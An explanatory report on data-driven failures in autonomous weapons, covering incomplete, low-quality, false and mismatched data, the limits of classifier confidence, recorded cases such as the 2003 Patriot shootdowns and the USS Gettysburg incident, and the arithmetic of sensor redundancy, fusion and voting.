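# Handling data-driven failures in autonomous weapons: redundant sensors, sensor fusion, out-of-distribution detection and the rules that could require them

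## What is a data-driven failure in an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Cameras, radars or other sensors measure the surroundings, software uses these data to determine whether a target is present, and the weapon attacks or holds off accordingly. A data-driven failure is a harmful or useless action caused by the data when no part is broken. The fault may lie in the data the system receives in use or in the data from which its software learned. A drone that attacks a tractor because its software labelled the tractor a missile launcher has a data-driven failure, but one that crashes because a rotor snapped does not.

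*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes three ways to define an autonomous weapon: by its technical attributes, by the role that remains for the human, or by the tasks it can carry out alone. The definition above is task-based, because selecting and engaging targets are tasks. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses much the same wording. Spazian and colleagues also warn against confusing autonomy with intelligence, since a fairly crude machine can be autonomous if its users give it enough latitude.

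Weapons that detect a target and apply force based on sensor readings have existed for years. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) notes that most of the older ones were defensive, often stood in a fixed place with their operator nearby, and had fixed target profiles that limited what they could engage. Newer systems can cover larger areas for longer, potentially with target profiles that are more complex or that change. A drone that searches a district for hours collects much more varied sensor data than a gun on a ship's deck, usually with nobody beside it to notice that something looks odd.

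### One engagement, from sensor to action

Spazian and colleagues advise treating an autonomous weapon as a "system of systems", in which sensors, algorithms, controls and moving parts all affect the outcome, rather than as just AI and a warhead. A hypothetical engagement shows why. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, is sent to destroy tanks inside a square of countryside.

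1. Sensing. The camera turns light into a grid of numbers. Smoke can hide half the scene, vibration can blur it, and an enemy can put a decoy in it.
2. Processing. Software cleans up the image, cuts out regions that may contain an object and attaches a position to each. Dropped frames or a forged navigation signal can do damage here even when the picture is perfect.
3. Classification. A recognition program gives each region a label, such as "tank" or "truck", and a score. Old data matters at this point as well as new, because the program's answer depends on the examples from which it learned.
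4. Decision. The software compares label, score and position with the limits the commander set. An out-of-date map can mislead it. More often, perhaps, the rule is sound and the label is wrong, and a sound rule applied to a wrong label produces a wrong attack.
5. Action. The munition dives, still taking readings to steer by. In one of the scenarios in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a miscalculated distance shifts the aim from the front of a tank to a piece of playground equipment.

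Errors pass down this chain and can also reach the people who use its output. Arthur Holland Michel, a UNIDIR researcher, gave Popular Science the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. The soldiers who act on that rating might not know it was wrong, and in a fast-moving situation they might have no time to check.

The chain also starts before the engagement. UNIDIR's *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) follows data through creation, collection, organisation and use. In a summary of that primer, UNIDIR (2021) writes that an algorithm needs data for training and then for every decision.

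### Written rules and learned recognition

Recognition software is broadly either rule-based or learned. In a rule-based system, engineers write down the conditions that define a target. For example, a ship's defensive gun might engage anything that flies towards the ship above a certain speed and below a certain height. In a learned system, engineers train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, instead of writing the conditions themselves. They give the network thousands of examples labelled with the right answer, and a training procedure adjusts the values until the network's answers mostly match the labels.

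The "vast majority" of AI now in weapons is rule-based, according to *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026). Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, gives no count and notes that militaries do not readily share performance problems. She also calls computer vision, which today mostly means learned recognition, a cornerstone of lethal autonomous weapons, and describes significant efforts to bring learned systems into weapons. Data-driven failures may therefore be a bigger problem in systems arriving now than in those that navies have operated for decades.

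ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that urges the US Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, lists three weaknesses of learned systems that differ greatly from the failures of rule-based ones: opacity, "distributional fragility" and susceptibility to hostile manipulation. An engineer can read the rule in the ship's gun and see that a friendly aircraft flying low and fast would satisfy it, but a neural network contains no such rule to read. Bad data can still make a rule-based system fail, because a forged radar echo can satisfy a written rule.

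A model learns to recognise things from training data, which people usually have to label by hand. According to *The Battle with Data*, from Marine Corps University Press, correctly labelled data for military applications often remain scarce, because the internet offers an enormous stock of pictures of birds and stop signs but nothing comparable exists for the output of specialised military sensors. Developers partly fill the gap with simulation. *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy*, from the US defence information centre DSIAC, describes the usual process, in which engineers build a model of the vehicle, run it through simulated surroundings to generate training data, and then transfer the result to real hardware for testing. For military platforms, the training can take months or years. Simulation also adds another way in which the data may differ from the real world.

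### The four data problems

Spazian and colleagues say the four most common data problems are incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and differences between the data a system receives in use and the data its developers used to build it. They consider every autonomous system vulnerable to these problems.

Data is incomplete when something relevant never reaches the software, even if everything the sensors recorded is accurate. Holland Michel told Popular Science that a weapon programmed to attack only other machines could still end up targeting the personnel at a building if it collected incomplete data about the site.

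Low-quality data is already degraded when it reaches the software, for example because dust, smoke or vibration has obscured or damaged a sensor. Even a speck of dust might, in a particular light, lead an algorithm to classify a civilian object as a military one, according to Holland Michel in a May 2021 *Economist* article excerpted in Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes*.

Data can be clean and complete but still false, often because an enemy has made it so. In a hypothetical example from Popular Science, an autonomous scout takes its location from a nearby mobile phone tower while an adversary feeds it false information, so it marks the wrong street as safe for soldiers. Some tricks need very little equipment. Researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph. Others stuck a paper label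 reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition program classified the apple as an iPod. Civilian engineers rarely face opponents with a reason to deceive their systems, but soldiers have always used camouflage and deception.

A mismatch between development and use can arise without enemy interference or a dirty sensor. In the example from *The Economist*, a weapon trained on pictures of Russian uniforms encounters Chinese ones. Its recognition is less reliable even though the camera works, the light is good and the image is sharp and accurate.

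These problems can overlap. Fog lowers image quality, and if the developers collected their examples in a desert, it also creates a mismatch. The distinction is still useful because a check for blurred images will not flag a sharp image of an unfamiliar uniform.

### Why a machine in working order fails

A self-test can usually detect an ordinary engineering fault, such as a dead camera that sends no picture. It does not detect a data-driven failure, because each component is working as specified. Self-driving cars have this kind of failure when they brake hard for obstacles that do not exist. Cummings writes that nobody knows for certain what causes this braking, though some evidence points to shadows, and a low sun that washes out the sensors may contribute.

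Developers train a model on one set of examples and test it on another, but they usually draw both sets from the same source. The test score is therefore an average over conditions like those in that source, and it predicts performance in use well only if the conditions of use are similar. This kind of training assumes that the data are comprehensive and representative of the place of deployment. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability* states that this assumption "rarely holds" in defence, where data may be sparse, degraded or deliberately adversarial.

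Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which users operate it. It can lower a model's accuracy even when no single image is unusual. For example, a hypothetical classifier might be right 99% of the time in clear weather and 59% of the time in fog. If 90% of the test images are clear and the rest are foggy, its test score is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59%, or 95%. In a valley where four days in five are foggy, the same model's accuracy would be 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 59%, or 67%, only because the mix of weather is different.

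A harder case is an input unlike anything in the training data. Engineers call it an out-of-distribution (OOD) input when the difference makes the model's answer unreliable. Many classifiers attach a number to each label, often called confidence, and a weapon could hold its fire whenever the number is low. But the number may not be low for an OOD input, because the software can compute it only for the labels it has. *Artificial intelligence*, an explainer from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes a network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. Given a picture of an elephant, the network still divides 100% between "cat" and "dog", because it has no other labels.

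The arithmetic makes the weakness plain. A typical classifier first computes a raw score for each label, according to how much supporting evidence it finds, and then converts the scores into shares. With two labels, tank and truck, and raw scores a and b:

confidence in "tank" = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where e is the constant 2.718. Suppose a clear picture of a tank scores 9 for "tank" and 7 for "truck". The formula gives 88%. Now suppose that a combine harvester, which appeared nowhere in the training data, scores 3 and 1. The evidence for either label is much weaker, yet the formula again gives 88%, because only the gap between the scores affects the result. Sometimes an unfamiliar object does produce a near-even split, and the low number is then a useful warning. But the formula does not guarantee one. Confidence measures how far one known label beats the other known labels, which is a different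 thing from the chance that the answer is right.

Developers can respond by stating the weapon's operating envelope, the set of conditions (place, weather, targets, time) for which they have designed and tested it. A claim that the weapon is reliable means little without one. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, an article in the journal *Ethics and Armed Forces*, similarly argues that it makes sense to ask whether a system is reliable for a given task and a particular user, not whether it is reliable in general. An envelope helps a commander keep a desert-trained system out of fog. It helps less with surprises inside its limits, because people write envelopes in terms they can name and measure. A strange object can still turn up at an approved time and place in approved weather.

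### Known unknowns

UNIDIR's main study of the subject, *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), is about these surprises. According to the study, an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data used to develop and test it. Wartime conditions make all four hard to ensure. Performance in use will therefore not always match performance in tests, and the systems will be liable to failures "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". The title refers to these failures, which people can know will happen but cannot list beforehand.

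*Inevitable* here means that a failure will eventually occur over long use, even if one is unlikely in any single engagement. If an unforeseen input caused an error in one engagement in a thousand, and engagements were independent, the chance of at least one error in 5,000 engagements would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. The real rate is unknown, but any rate above zero makes an error almost certain if enough weapons operate for long enough.

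An error is unforeseeable if it never appeared in testing. In one example from Popular Science, tests reveal that a targeting camera may confuse trees with civilians, so soldiers know to look out for that mistake. In another, an infrared sensor picks up several radiators standing close together and the software classifies them as people. If no test included anything like this, the soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting is over. More testing would reveal some of these errors but cannot be expected to reveal them all, since, as Spazian and colleagues observe, tests cannot necessarily cover every problem that a complex system might meet in a complex environment. An industry source made a similar point about target recognition to Breaking Defense, saying that a war is almost certain to bring "weird things we've never seen before".

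In UNIDIR's (2021) press release announcing the study, Holland Michel went further and called autonomous systems unique among complex weapons in that their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". *Unique* is probably too strong, as complicated machines without any autonomy have surprised their makers too. Self-driving car crashes give decent support to the weaker claim that designers of learned systems miss important kinds of failure. Cummings sorted such crashes in California in 2023 into four categories, and the two that designers had not anticipated accounted for 83% of them. Those designers could test their cars on the actual streets beforehand, whereas weapon designers mostly cannot test in the actual war. The same unpredictability makes it hard to say who is responsible when such a failure kills someone.

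### Three safeguards, and some early doubts

Redundancy is one of the three main technical safeguards against these failures. It means having more than one component for a task, so that the task can continue if one component fails. It helps mostly with incomplete and low-quality data. For example, a second camera can take over when mud covers the first.

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. The sensors often use different modalities, such as visible light, infrared, radar or sound. Fusion can fill gaps, average out noise and offer some protection against false data. For example, a plywood tank may look real to a camera, but an infrared sensor would detect no engine heat.

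An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar an input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It is meant to catch mismatches between the conditions in development and those in use, the problem that better or additional sensors do least to solve. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), safety researchers at the University of York who reviewed these methods, treat OOD detection as part of showing that an autonomous system can cope with novel situations throughout its life.

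Each safeguard misses many failures. If two identical cameras feed the same model, the model will give an unfamiliar uniform the same wrong label from both. An out-of-distribution detector is unlikely to flag a decoy that closely resembles the training data.

Holland Michel's study considers a range of policy and technical solutions, and UNIDIR's researchers have not treated the technical ones as a cure. Spazian and colleagues write that such measures may not be fully effective and may introduce new risks, citing UNIDIR's 2016 paper *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* for both points. One doubt is that it is unclear how far software that its designers can inspect and alter prevents hidden interactions in highly autonomous systems, especially those that optimise themselves. Another is that redundancy can make a system more complex and can weaken human oversight through automation bias,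 the tendency of people to trust a machine's output over their own judgement. For example, an operator who knows that three sensors agree may stop checking. The 2016 paper also suggested that teams of humans and machines would not be enough, on their own, to prevent unintended harm.

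## What do recorded failures show?

The most fully documented cases involve Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. Patriot uses written rules to identify targets. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it, so Patriot meets the task-based definition of an autonomous weapon.

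According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept missiles at the edge of space in a nuclear war. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, notes that Patriot works lower down, in more cluttered and ambiguous skies. Using a system in conditions it wasn't developed for can therefore affect rules written by engineers as well as rules learned from data. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. That caution faded after Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

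### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's radar tracked it as it began descending from about 18,000 feet. The battery's software displayed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, flying straight at the battery. The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

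The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which listed eight contributory factors. One was the criteria Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles. They covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a jet descending to land met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

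The battery's crew lacked information for several other reasons. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

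Incomplete data was the main problem. The Tornado's IFF transponder had failed, but the Patriot battery's own encrypted IFF interrogator worked throughout. Patriot's software treated the lack of a reply as evidence of a missile, although a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder would not reply either. US Central Command's account, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure. The British board agreed that a reply would have prevented the attack, but thought that a short delay would probably have been enough, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

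After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the software could stay in automatic mode without firing. The second shooting happened under this arrangement on 2 April, as two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq. According to Central Command's account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

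Hawley describes the order differently. By his account, the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley also writes that investigators later attributed the false missile track to electromagnetic interference with the radar.

According to that account, the data were false, although no enemy had falsified them. The second battery's report seemed to confirm the data, but it could not have done so if the same interference had affected both radars. Central Command did not explain in its public summary why the operators were fooled.

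A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success because it engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the two mistaken shootings amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties. But Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) counts only 11 engagements by US Patriot units, so 2 in 11, or 18%, were attacks on friendly aircraft. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very low error rate per flight can mean that a large share of engagements are attacks on friendly aircraft.

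Patriot's weaknesses were known beforehand, so Holland Michel's warning about failures that nobody can anticipate does not fit the system well. The encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board task force was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot's software could misclassify what its radar tracked. Hawley writes that developers did not fully correct this and that the information never reached operator training, where the Army instead taught crews to trust the system.

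A similar shooting happened at sea on 22 December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after identifying it as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi forces, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* lists the data problems investigators found. The link that shared aircraft positions across the strike group kept dropping out, some IFF displays were stale or missing, and IFF replies did not always match the shared tracks. In its own summary, the US Navy blames too little joint training, weak cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. The case is therefore weak evidence about autonomy, but the data were incomplete and out of date in much the same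 way as in 2003.

### An Air Force trial and a tree

There is much less public evidence on learned recognition. The best-known military example is a trial that US Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021, reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had worked well when it searched for a single surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. Testers then had it search for several missiles using data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence remained at 90%.

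This was a mismatch between development and use, and Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The gap between confidence and accuracy matters more than the low accuracy. If the program's 90% confidence had been accurate, about 90 of every 100 answers would have been right, but about 25 were. If most of the individual scores were close to 90%, a rule to hold fire when confidence was below 80% would have let most of the wrong answers through.

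The trial is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The figures come from one general's spoken remarks, with no published data, sample size or accuracy before the change. The article calls the change a "subtle tweak", but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so outsiders cannot tell which caused the failure. Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy in real conditions, but the original article describes a test. The trial involved no weapon, and nobody acted on the wrong answers.

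An even smaller case dates from October 2020, when David Viens, a vice-president of the sensor company FLIR, presented video from its SkyRaider drone and spoke of software that could distinguish armed from unarmed people and military from civilian vehicles. Breaking Defense's *Industry Starts Work On Weapons That Can See* reports that the video briefly put the same recognition box around a tree as around a person walking through a car park a few feet away. A screenshot shows both labelled as people and two vehicles labelled correctly. Popular Science later wrote that the video had marked them as "identical targets". That wording is slightly stronger, because the box was a recognition label and no weapon was aiming at anything. The journalist Kelsey Atherton took the screenshot and wrote the later article, so the two accounts are not independent.

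An error rate can't be calculated from one brief error. The cause is unknown, though a mismatch is plausible. In the same Breaking Defense article, Patrick Biltgen of the defence contractor Perspecta said that algorithms tend to learn what things look like "only under optimal conditions" and that many are designed to discard unusual data. The error was obvious to a viewer because the tree and the person were both on screen, but a soldier who received only the label "person" would not have had that evidence.

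### Evidence from Ukraine and Iran

With many "AI drones" in Ukraine, a pilot picks the target on the camera image and the software keeps the drone pointed at it for the rest of the flight, so these drones are not autonomous weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) describes this kind of machine vision as memorising an image of a target and locking onto it, even if it moves. Automatic target recognition goes further, because the software itself finds and labels possible targets. Most of the impressive figures are for locking on or navigating, so they provide little evidence of whether software can tell a tank from a tractor.

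Ukraine's Ministry of Defence published one measured result in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI guidance*, which describes a common test for seven manufacturers. Each drone had to fly 2 km, detect and acquire a moving light armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven manufacturers passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of up to three attempts.

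Shared conditions and a stated pass mark make this test much better evidence than a sales video, but three attempts are very few. If a drone hits with probability p and the attempts are independent, its chance of hitting at least twice in three attempts is 3p² − 2p³. A drone that hits half the time passes half the time, and one that hits 70% of the time passes 78% of the time. The published scenario also had only one type of target and mentioned no decoys or civilian vehicles, so the test did not measure how often the software would attack the wrong thing.

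CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from a Washington think tank, makes the much larger claim that autonomous navigation raises the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. According to the report, as quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), this is mainly because the drone no longer needs constant manual control or a stable radio link. The improvement may be real, but it comes from overcoming jamming and pilot error, not from better recognition. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* notes that the report draws on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, so its figures are better read as informed estimates than as measurements.

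CSIS also describes how Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets, partly because cheap onboard chips cannot run large ones. Engineers can retrain such a model quickly when the enemy changes its vehicles or camouflage. But a small dataset presumably covers less of what the model will encounter on the battlefield.

Camouflage already causes many misses. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He gave no data, but manufacturers have little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of their own technology, so his estimate deserves more weight than most industry claims. Camouflage can cause two of the four data problems. It can make the data incomplete by hiding the vehicle altogether, or false by making the vehicle look like something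 else. Matviyuk said his company leaves the final strike to an operator to avoid hitting civilians.

In June 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced that an interceptor had automated 95% of an engagement with a Russian Shahed attack drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). That figure measures how much of the process was automated, not how accurate it was. DW reports that Ukrainian soldiers described crashes and a low hit rate in 2025 tests of the HX-2, an AI-equipped drone from the German company Helsing. Helsing disputes the reports. Even if the soldiers are right, a crash shortly after take-off could be an ordinary engineering fault rather than a data-driven failure.

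The most useful figures on recognition in poor weather come from Maven, a US targeting platform that combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The drop looks like an effect of low-quality data, but without knowing the mix of objects and conditions, we cannot use these figures to predict how a particular weapon would perform.

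The same article covers a US strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The site had once been part of a neighbouring naval compound. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had used outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had helped select the target, but by late March the Pentagon had not given an official explanation. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, and Matviyuk, who has no inside knowledge, thought it had almost certainly flown to the coordinates it was given. Even a perfect sensor and classifier would not necessarily correct an error in a target list.

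### Self-driving cars in California

There is a sizeable public record of failures for self-driving cars, but not for autonomous weapons. US regulators require companies to report crashes on public roads while some form of autonomy is engaged. Cummings's four categories of Californian crashes from 2023 come from these reports.

| Category | Share of crashes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car braked hard, apparently for something that was not there, and another vehicle hit it from behind |
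| Unexpected action by others | 33% | Another road user did something unusual and the car responded badly |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car hit something real that it had not detected, such as a pole or a gate |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car sensed its surroundings correctly but chose a bad manoeuvre |

Cummings treats false and missed detections as perception problems and the other two categories as planning problems. She describes each category and gives examples, but some cases are hard to place, and she gives no detailed procedure for classifying them.

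In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian at night and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car operated by the company Cruise. The Cruise car detected her and braked hard but still struck her, and she fell underneath. It then failed to detect her there and pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She spent almost a year in hospital. Cummings uses this crash to illustrate unexpected actions by others, but the dragging could also count as a missed detection.

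The data were incomplete because the car had no sensor that could see underneath it. But its camera had detected the woman, and its accelerometers registered a collision just afterwards. According to Cummings, the software had also predicted a collision at least seven seconds before the impact, and the car sped up as it approached the predicted point. The vision software kept no memory of the woman once she was out of view. So a machine can receive useful readings that don't affect what it does.

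The largest category, which Cummings calls "possible" false detections, rests on an inference. About 30% of crashes involving human drivers are struck-from-behind crashes, compared with 50% for the self-driving cars, and Cummings reads the excess as a sign that the cars brake for obstacles that do not exist. This phantom braking is well established, and US regulators opened an investigation into it in Teslas after deaths and serious injuries. It remains uncertain how many of the Californian crashes it caused.

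Some of these crashes would presumably have happened anyway. Out of 100 self-driving crashes, 50 were cases in which the car was struck from behind. If the proportion were 30%, as it is for human drivers, the other 50 crashes would be accompanied by about 21 such cases, 29 fewer than the actual 50. False detections would then explain about 29% of all the crashes rather than 50%.

Even the excess of struck-from-behind crashes could have a cause other than phantom obstacles. Their share would rise if self-driving cars had fewer crashes of other kinds. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes and are struck from behind in 30 of them. If self-driving cars were struck from behind just as often but had only half as many other crashes, they would have 65 crashes, and the struck-from-behind share would be 46%. The cars might also brake for real objects more abruptly than the drivers behind them expect.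 Finding the cause would require sensor logs of what each car had detected when it braked.

The comparison with weapons holds better for kinds of failure than for percentages. A weapon with learned vision can also detect things that are not there, but it may attack a phantom target, whereas a car usually brakes for a phantom obstacle. Soldiers also have strong reasons to behave in ways that the developers of an enemy's software did not expect, and armies have much less data to train on than car companies. The Californian figures may even make the technology look better than it is, since Cummings points out that every self-driving company relies on remote human operators to help its cars. The comparison also applies mainly to newer weapons, since most AI in today's weapons is rule-based.

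### What the public record leaves out

The Patriot cases are unusually well documented because the dead were allied aircrew. British investigators had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from witnesses on both sides. Even so, the full Defense Science Board report is classified, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, according to The Washington Post. A drone that destroys a misidentified farm vehicle in enemy-held territory will rarely leave comparable evidence, and near misses leave even less. Hawley mentions reports of close calls between Patriot and friendly aircraft in 1991, but they are anecdotal.

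Sometimes the attacker does not know the result either. A Ukrainian maker of targeting software, with more than 15,000 units sold, told The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 that it could not always confirm strikes visually because electronic warfare is heavy around valuable targets. It could confirm three destroyed tanks and a number of strikes on logistics. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of attacks and the number that went wrong, and no military has published either for drones with automatic recognition.

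None of these cases is a confirmed failure of a weapon that used learned recognition to choose a target and then attacked it without an operator. This may be because few forces have used such weapons or because nobody has reported the failures. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in August that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claimed drones in a test had selected and killed targets without any human oversight. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably will not, because it officially denies fielding such weapons.

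## When does a second sensor help?

A second sensor helps when it still gives a good reading while the first one doesn't. How often that happens depends on what the two have in common.

The simplest form of redundancy is an identical spare, such as a second camera of the same model pointing the same way, but fog blinds both cameras. Different sensors for one task, such as a camera and a radar that both look for vehicles, share fewer weaknesses. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach in Mobileye's self-driving system, where one half uses only cameras, the other uses only radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and each builds its own picture of the surroundings. Engineers can also run different software on one sensor, such as two recognition programs that read the same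 camera. One program may catch the other's mistake, but neither can recognise something the camera never captured.

Engineers use the word "channel" for a sensor and the software that interprets it. They can combine several channels through sensor fusion, or keep them separate and compare their outputs.

### Two channels or three

When two channels disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. That is enough if the system has a safe response. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) gives the example of the Airbus A310, in which two programs on separate processors control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay, and the crew can land using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg,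 a disagreement between two programs turns the signals red. For a weapon, the safe response is usually to hold fire, though holding fire is not safe when a ship's gun faces a real missile.

With three channels, the system can follow the two that agree and ignore the third, so it keeps working after one failure. This assumes that the two that agree are right.

Suppose each sensor gives a wrong reading 1% of the time, and the failures are independent. Both sensors in a pair are then wrong 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or 1 time in 10,000. Exactly one is wrong about 1 time in 50, and the system has to stop because the readings disagree. With three sensors, at least two are wrong about 1 time in 3,400. A wrong majority among three sensors is therefore about three times as likely as a double failure in a pair, but the three-sensor system rarely has to stop.

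### Failures with a shared cause

These figures depend heavily on independence. A common-cause failure is the failure of several components together for one shared reason, such as ice, jamming or a maintenance error. Suppose each sensor still fails 1% of the time, but a tenth of those failures have a cause that affects both. The shared cause then strikes 0.1% of the time, and each sensor fails for its own reasons 0.9% of the time:

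chance that both fail ≈ 0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.108%, or about 1 in 925

The pair now fails more than ten times as often as the independent pair, even though nine-tenths of the failures are still independent. Adding more sensors of the same kind barely helps, because a hundred of them would still fail together 1 time in 1,000. An engineer then gains more by removing the shared cause than by adding sensors.

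An Airbus A321 had this problem on 5 November 2014. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* identifies the flight as Lufthansa 1829 from Bilbao to Munich. Germany's air accident investigation bureau describes the incident in an interim report (BFU, 2015). The aircraft had three vanes that measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. The wings stall if this angle is too large, so the flight computers push the nose down when it passes a limit. During the climb, two of the three vanes froze within about a minute of each other, at readings of 4.2° and 4.6°.

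The limit falls as the aircraft speeds up, and it had dropped to 4.2° by the time the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot. The computers had calculated an angle of 4.5° from the frozen vanes, so they pitched the nose down. The aircraft, with 109 people on board, reached a descent rate of 4,000 feet per minute and lost about 4,000 feet before the commander levelled it by pulling his stick fully back.

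The third vane worked throughout, but the computers used only the first two for this calculation unless their monitoring had rejected one of those two. The monitoring compared each reading with the average of all three. If the true angle had been 1.4°, for example, the average would have been 3.4°, which is 0.8° and 1.2° from the frozen readings but 2° from the correct one. About a minute after the order to push the nose down, the computers rejected the working vane.

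So the vote discarded the only good data, though it did not start the descent. The BFU and the manufacturer later examined all three vanes and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage, which makes the incident a data-driven failure.

### Which mistake should the rule prevent?

A recogniser can wrongly accept a civilian vehicle as a target or miss a real target, and the rule for combining two recognisers usually reduces one of these errors and increases the other. Suppose each recogniser wrongly accepts 5% of civilian vehicles and misses 10% of real targets, and their errors are independent.

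| Rule for attacking | Civilian vehicles wrongly accepted | Real targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| One recogniser alone | 5% | 10% |
| Two, and both must agree | 0.25% | 19% |
| Two, and either suffices | 9.75% | 1% |
| Three, and a majority decides | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Suppose each recogniser mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for targets and recognises 90% of real targets, and that their errors are independent. If both must agree before the weapon attacks, only 0.25% of civilian vehicles are at risk, but the weapon misses 19% of real targets. If either is enough, the weapon misses only 1% of real targets, but about 10% of civilian vehicles are at risk. Requiring two out of three recognisers to agree makes both errors less common than with a single recogniser.

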